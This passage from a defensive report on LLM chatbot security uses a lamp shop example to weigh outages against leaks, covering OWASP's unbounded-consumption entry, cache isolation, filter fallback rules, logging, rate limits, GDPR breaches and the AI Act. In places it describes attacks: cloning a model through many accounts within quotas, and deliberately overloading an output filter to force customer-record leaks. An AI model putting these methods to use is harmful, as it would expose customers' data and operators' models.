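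Whether the harm is permanent depends on what leaked or what people needed the service for. But the harm from an outage usually stops growing soon after the service returns, while strangers can copy and misuse a customer's leaked address for years after the shop fixes the fault. Fast recovery therefore limits the harm from an outage but does little about data that has already leaked.

Backups can weaken confidentiality, because each one is another copy that somebody could steal. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's data and demand money for the key. A good backup lets the company restore its data, but criminals who also took a copy can still publish it.

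### A category that covers both

OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption covers both availability and confidentiality. Four of the seven examples in the 2025 version are ways to overload a service or run up its bill. The other three are ways to steal a model: extracting part of it through its public interface, training an imitation on its answers, and harvesting its weights through a side channel. OWASP groups them together because they all exploit an application that lets people run the model without adequate limits. The 2026 entry still includes theft by cloning, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cloning breaches confidentiality even if every answer goes to a paying customer, because together the answers disclose how the model behaves.

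Grouping risks by the missing control helps a developer decide what to build. But most of the defences in the 2025 entry protect mainly one property. Hiding token probabilities makes a model harder to copy but does little to keep it running. Timeouts protect the service but do little to stop someone from copying the model with short questions that are quick to answer. Quotas help with both, though a quota that prevents an outage may be far too high to prevent copying. Suppose a competitor needs 500,000 answers to imitate the lamp shop's fine-tuned model and opens 50 accounts. With a quota of 1,000 requests per account per day, it can collect them in ten days. That is less than one request a second on average, which might not slow the service.

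A team working through OWASP's list should therefore write two requirements for this entry, one to keep the service running and one to prevent the model from being copied.

### Sharing a cache without revealing who used it

Although the two properties need separate requirements, the shop should consider them together when it chooses a defence. Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing a new defence simultaneously on all the attributes it affects. They also use the concept of a Pareto improvement, a change that significantly helps with one objective without harming another. Their example concerns accuracy and robustness, but the concept applies equally to secrecy and service.

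Shared caches save memory and computing time, but they can reveal that somebody has recently sent a particular text. Completely separate caches prevent this but use more memory and computing time. With the model described at the start of this report, a system prompt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 3.3 gigabytes. If the server kept a copy for every user, the copies for twelve users would almost fill the 40 gigabytes of free memory, even before those users sent any messages.

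The server can share one cached copy of the system prompt among all the shop's customers, because this reveals nothing about any of them. It can then keep a separate cache for each customer's order records and messages. This uses much less memory than complete separation and reveals no more about individual customers.

### When a filter can't keep up

The choice is harder when an output filter is overloaded. The software can send answers unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or block them, which they call failing closed. Gu and colleagues call the rule for such cases a fallback policy.

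Suppose the lamp shop's filter fails to check 1,000 answers during a busy hour. Of these, 400 use order records, and on average one in 2,000 such answers contains another customer's details. The other 600 use only public information about lamps.

| Rule for unchecked answers | Expected leaks in the hour | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Send them all | 0.2 | 0 |
| Block them all | 0 | 1,000 |
| Block only those that use order records | 0 | 400 |

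Blocking only the answers that use order records prevents the same leaks as blocking everything and lets 600 more customers have their answers, so blocking everything is a mistake here. Choosing between this rule and sending everything involves a trade-off, because the rule withholds 400 answers to prevent 0.2 leaks, or 2,000 answers for each leak prevented. Most of those 2,000 customers can ask again later or phone the shop. A leaked address could put someone in danger, so the shop should probably accept the inconvenience. A hospital might decide differently if the withheld answers were for nurses checking which drugs a patient can't tolerate.

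The table assumes ordinary customers. If an attacker overloads the filter on purpose and then asks for the records he wants, the average of one leak in 2,000 answers no longer applies. As long as he can overload it, the fallback rule determines whether he can cause a leak or an outage.

The shop can avoid much of the dilemma by switching off order look-ups whenever the filter falls behind. OWASP calls this general approach graceful degradation, which means keeping part of a service running under heavy load. In new conversations, the chatbot would have no order records to reveal but could still answer questions about lamps. It could also still reveal its system prompt or memorized training text, so the approach is safe only if these contain nothing sensitive.

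### Shutdowns, logs and rate limits

Switching off a leaking service prevents further disclosure but causes an outage, as when OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023. Often, only part of the service needs to be switched off. If the lamp shop's fault affects only order look-ups, the shop can disable those and leave the rest running.

A shop that shuts down its chatbot whenever someone reports a leak makes it easy to cause an outage with a false report, especially since chatbots can invent convincing secrets. Staff should first compare the reported text with the real system prompt, the customer records and any canaries, which may take only minutes. If they can't tell whether the leak is real, and it may involve customers' data, switching off the affected part is the safer choice for a lamp shop, though it might not be for an emergency service.

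Logs can help with both risks. Vassilev and colleagues note that monitoring and logging users' activity may let an operator notice attacks, ban the attacker or repair the flaw. OWASP recommends logging to detect unusual resource use. But a log of transcripts is a large collection of private text, and the users' chats in DeepSeek's exposed database came from logs.

The shop can reduce this danger because the two purposes need different records. Staff can find out who is overloading the chatbot from account numbers, times and token counts alone. They need the text of the conversations to check whether the chatbot gave away Ana's address. The shop could therefore keep the usage figures for a year and the transcripts for only 30 days. With 4,000 chats a day, a thief who copied the log would get 120,000 transcripts instead of 1.46 million. However, the shop could no longer reconstruct a leak it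 discovered two months after it happened.

Rate limits also help with both risks, but the useful limit is different for each. Against leaks, the number of attempts matters most. At the leak rate of 0.1% per request used earlier, a limit of 50 requests a day gives an attacker about a 5% chance of causing a leak each day, and the attacker can keep trying on later days. The same limit is much less useful against requests that each take a lot of computation.

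Invicti reports that, according to the 2026 entry on unbounded consumption, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. Under the entry, systems also need spending caps, controls that account for tokens, and circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it uses too much. The shop needs limits on both requests and tokens. Vassilev and colleagues warn that usage restrictions can also get in the way of legitimate use. For example, a customer furnishing a hotel may well have more than 50 questions about lamps.

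### Personal data breaches in EU law

If the lamp shop serves customers in the European Union, it has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as an accidental or unlawful breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to someone seeing it without authorization. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the "ongoing confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience" of the systems that process the data. The law therefore covers both leaks and outages, but only where they affect personal data.

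The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, distinguishes three types of breach in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A confidentiality breach is unauthorized or accidental disclosure of, or access to, personal data. An integrity breach is an unauthorized or accidental change to the data. An availability breach is an accidental or unauthorized loss of access to the data, or its destruction. One incident can involve all three.

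A loss of access to personal data can be a breach even if it is temporary and no attack caused it. The EDPB lists a power failure alongside a denial-of-service attack as examples of disruptions that can make personal data unavailable. Unavailability during planned maintenance isn't a breach.

A chatbot outage is a personal data breach only if it cuts off access to personal data. If a shop's chatbot stops working but staff and customers can still open order records on the shop's website, the shop has had a security incident at most. The case is less clear if staff can still open the records but customers could reach them only through the chatbot. The European Data Protection Board explains "loss" in terms of the controller, the organization that decides how and why to use the data. Here that is the shop, which still has access. But the board's guidelines also cite a definition of availability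 under which any authorized person must be able to reach the data on demand, and that arguably includes customers. A customer would have a stronger case if the outage kept them from information they urgently needed.

Article 33 currently requires an organization to report a breach to the authority, generally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to pose a risk to individuals (Mondaq, *Europe's Digital Omnibus*). The shop must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

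| Event | Personal data breach? | Report to the authority under the present rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives Ana's address to a stranger | Yes, of confidentiality | Yes, unless a risk to her is unlikely |
| A customer extracts the refund ceiling | No, it isn't personal data | No |
| The model is down for four hours, but the order records stay accessible | No | No |
| A flood of requests locks staff and customers out of the order records for an hour | Yes, of availability | Probably not, if nobody suffers beyond a short delay |
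| A fault destroys the only copy of the order records | Yes, of availability | Yes, unless a risk to customers is unlikely |

The speed of recovery can determine whether a company has to report an availability breach. Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, an article about the board's worked examples, describes a company that restored its data from electronic backups within a few hours of a ransomware attack. The attack did not affect its daily business, and the company didn't have to notify the authority. The article contrasts this with a company that needed five days to restore its data from paper backups. A quick repair does much less to reduce the risk from a confidentiality breach, because anyone who obtained the data still has it.

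The reporting rule may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a reform. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), organizations would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk, within 96 hours. Even fewer short outages would then need reporting. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position at that point, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations would begin only once it had. Until the reform becomes law, the 72-hour rule applies.

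### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a failure involves personal data, but its strictest duties cover only high-risk systems. A chatbot that sells lamps is very unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a chatbot that decides how urgently callers need care would probably qualify.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names "confidentiality attacks" among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. It doesn't mention denial of service by name, but two of its other requirements apply to availability. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their performance, which the Act defines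 as the ability to achieve their intended purpose. An attack that keeps a triage chatbot from answering in time affects that ability.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mondaq reports that the European Commission proposed a 16-month delay. The EU adopted the AI part of the reform on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency triage, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
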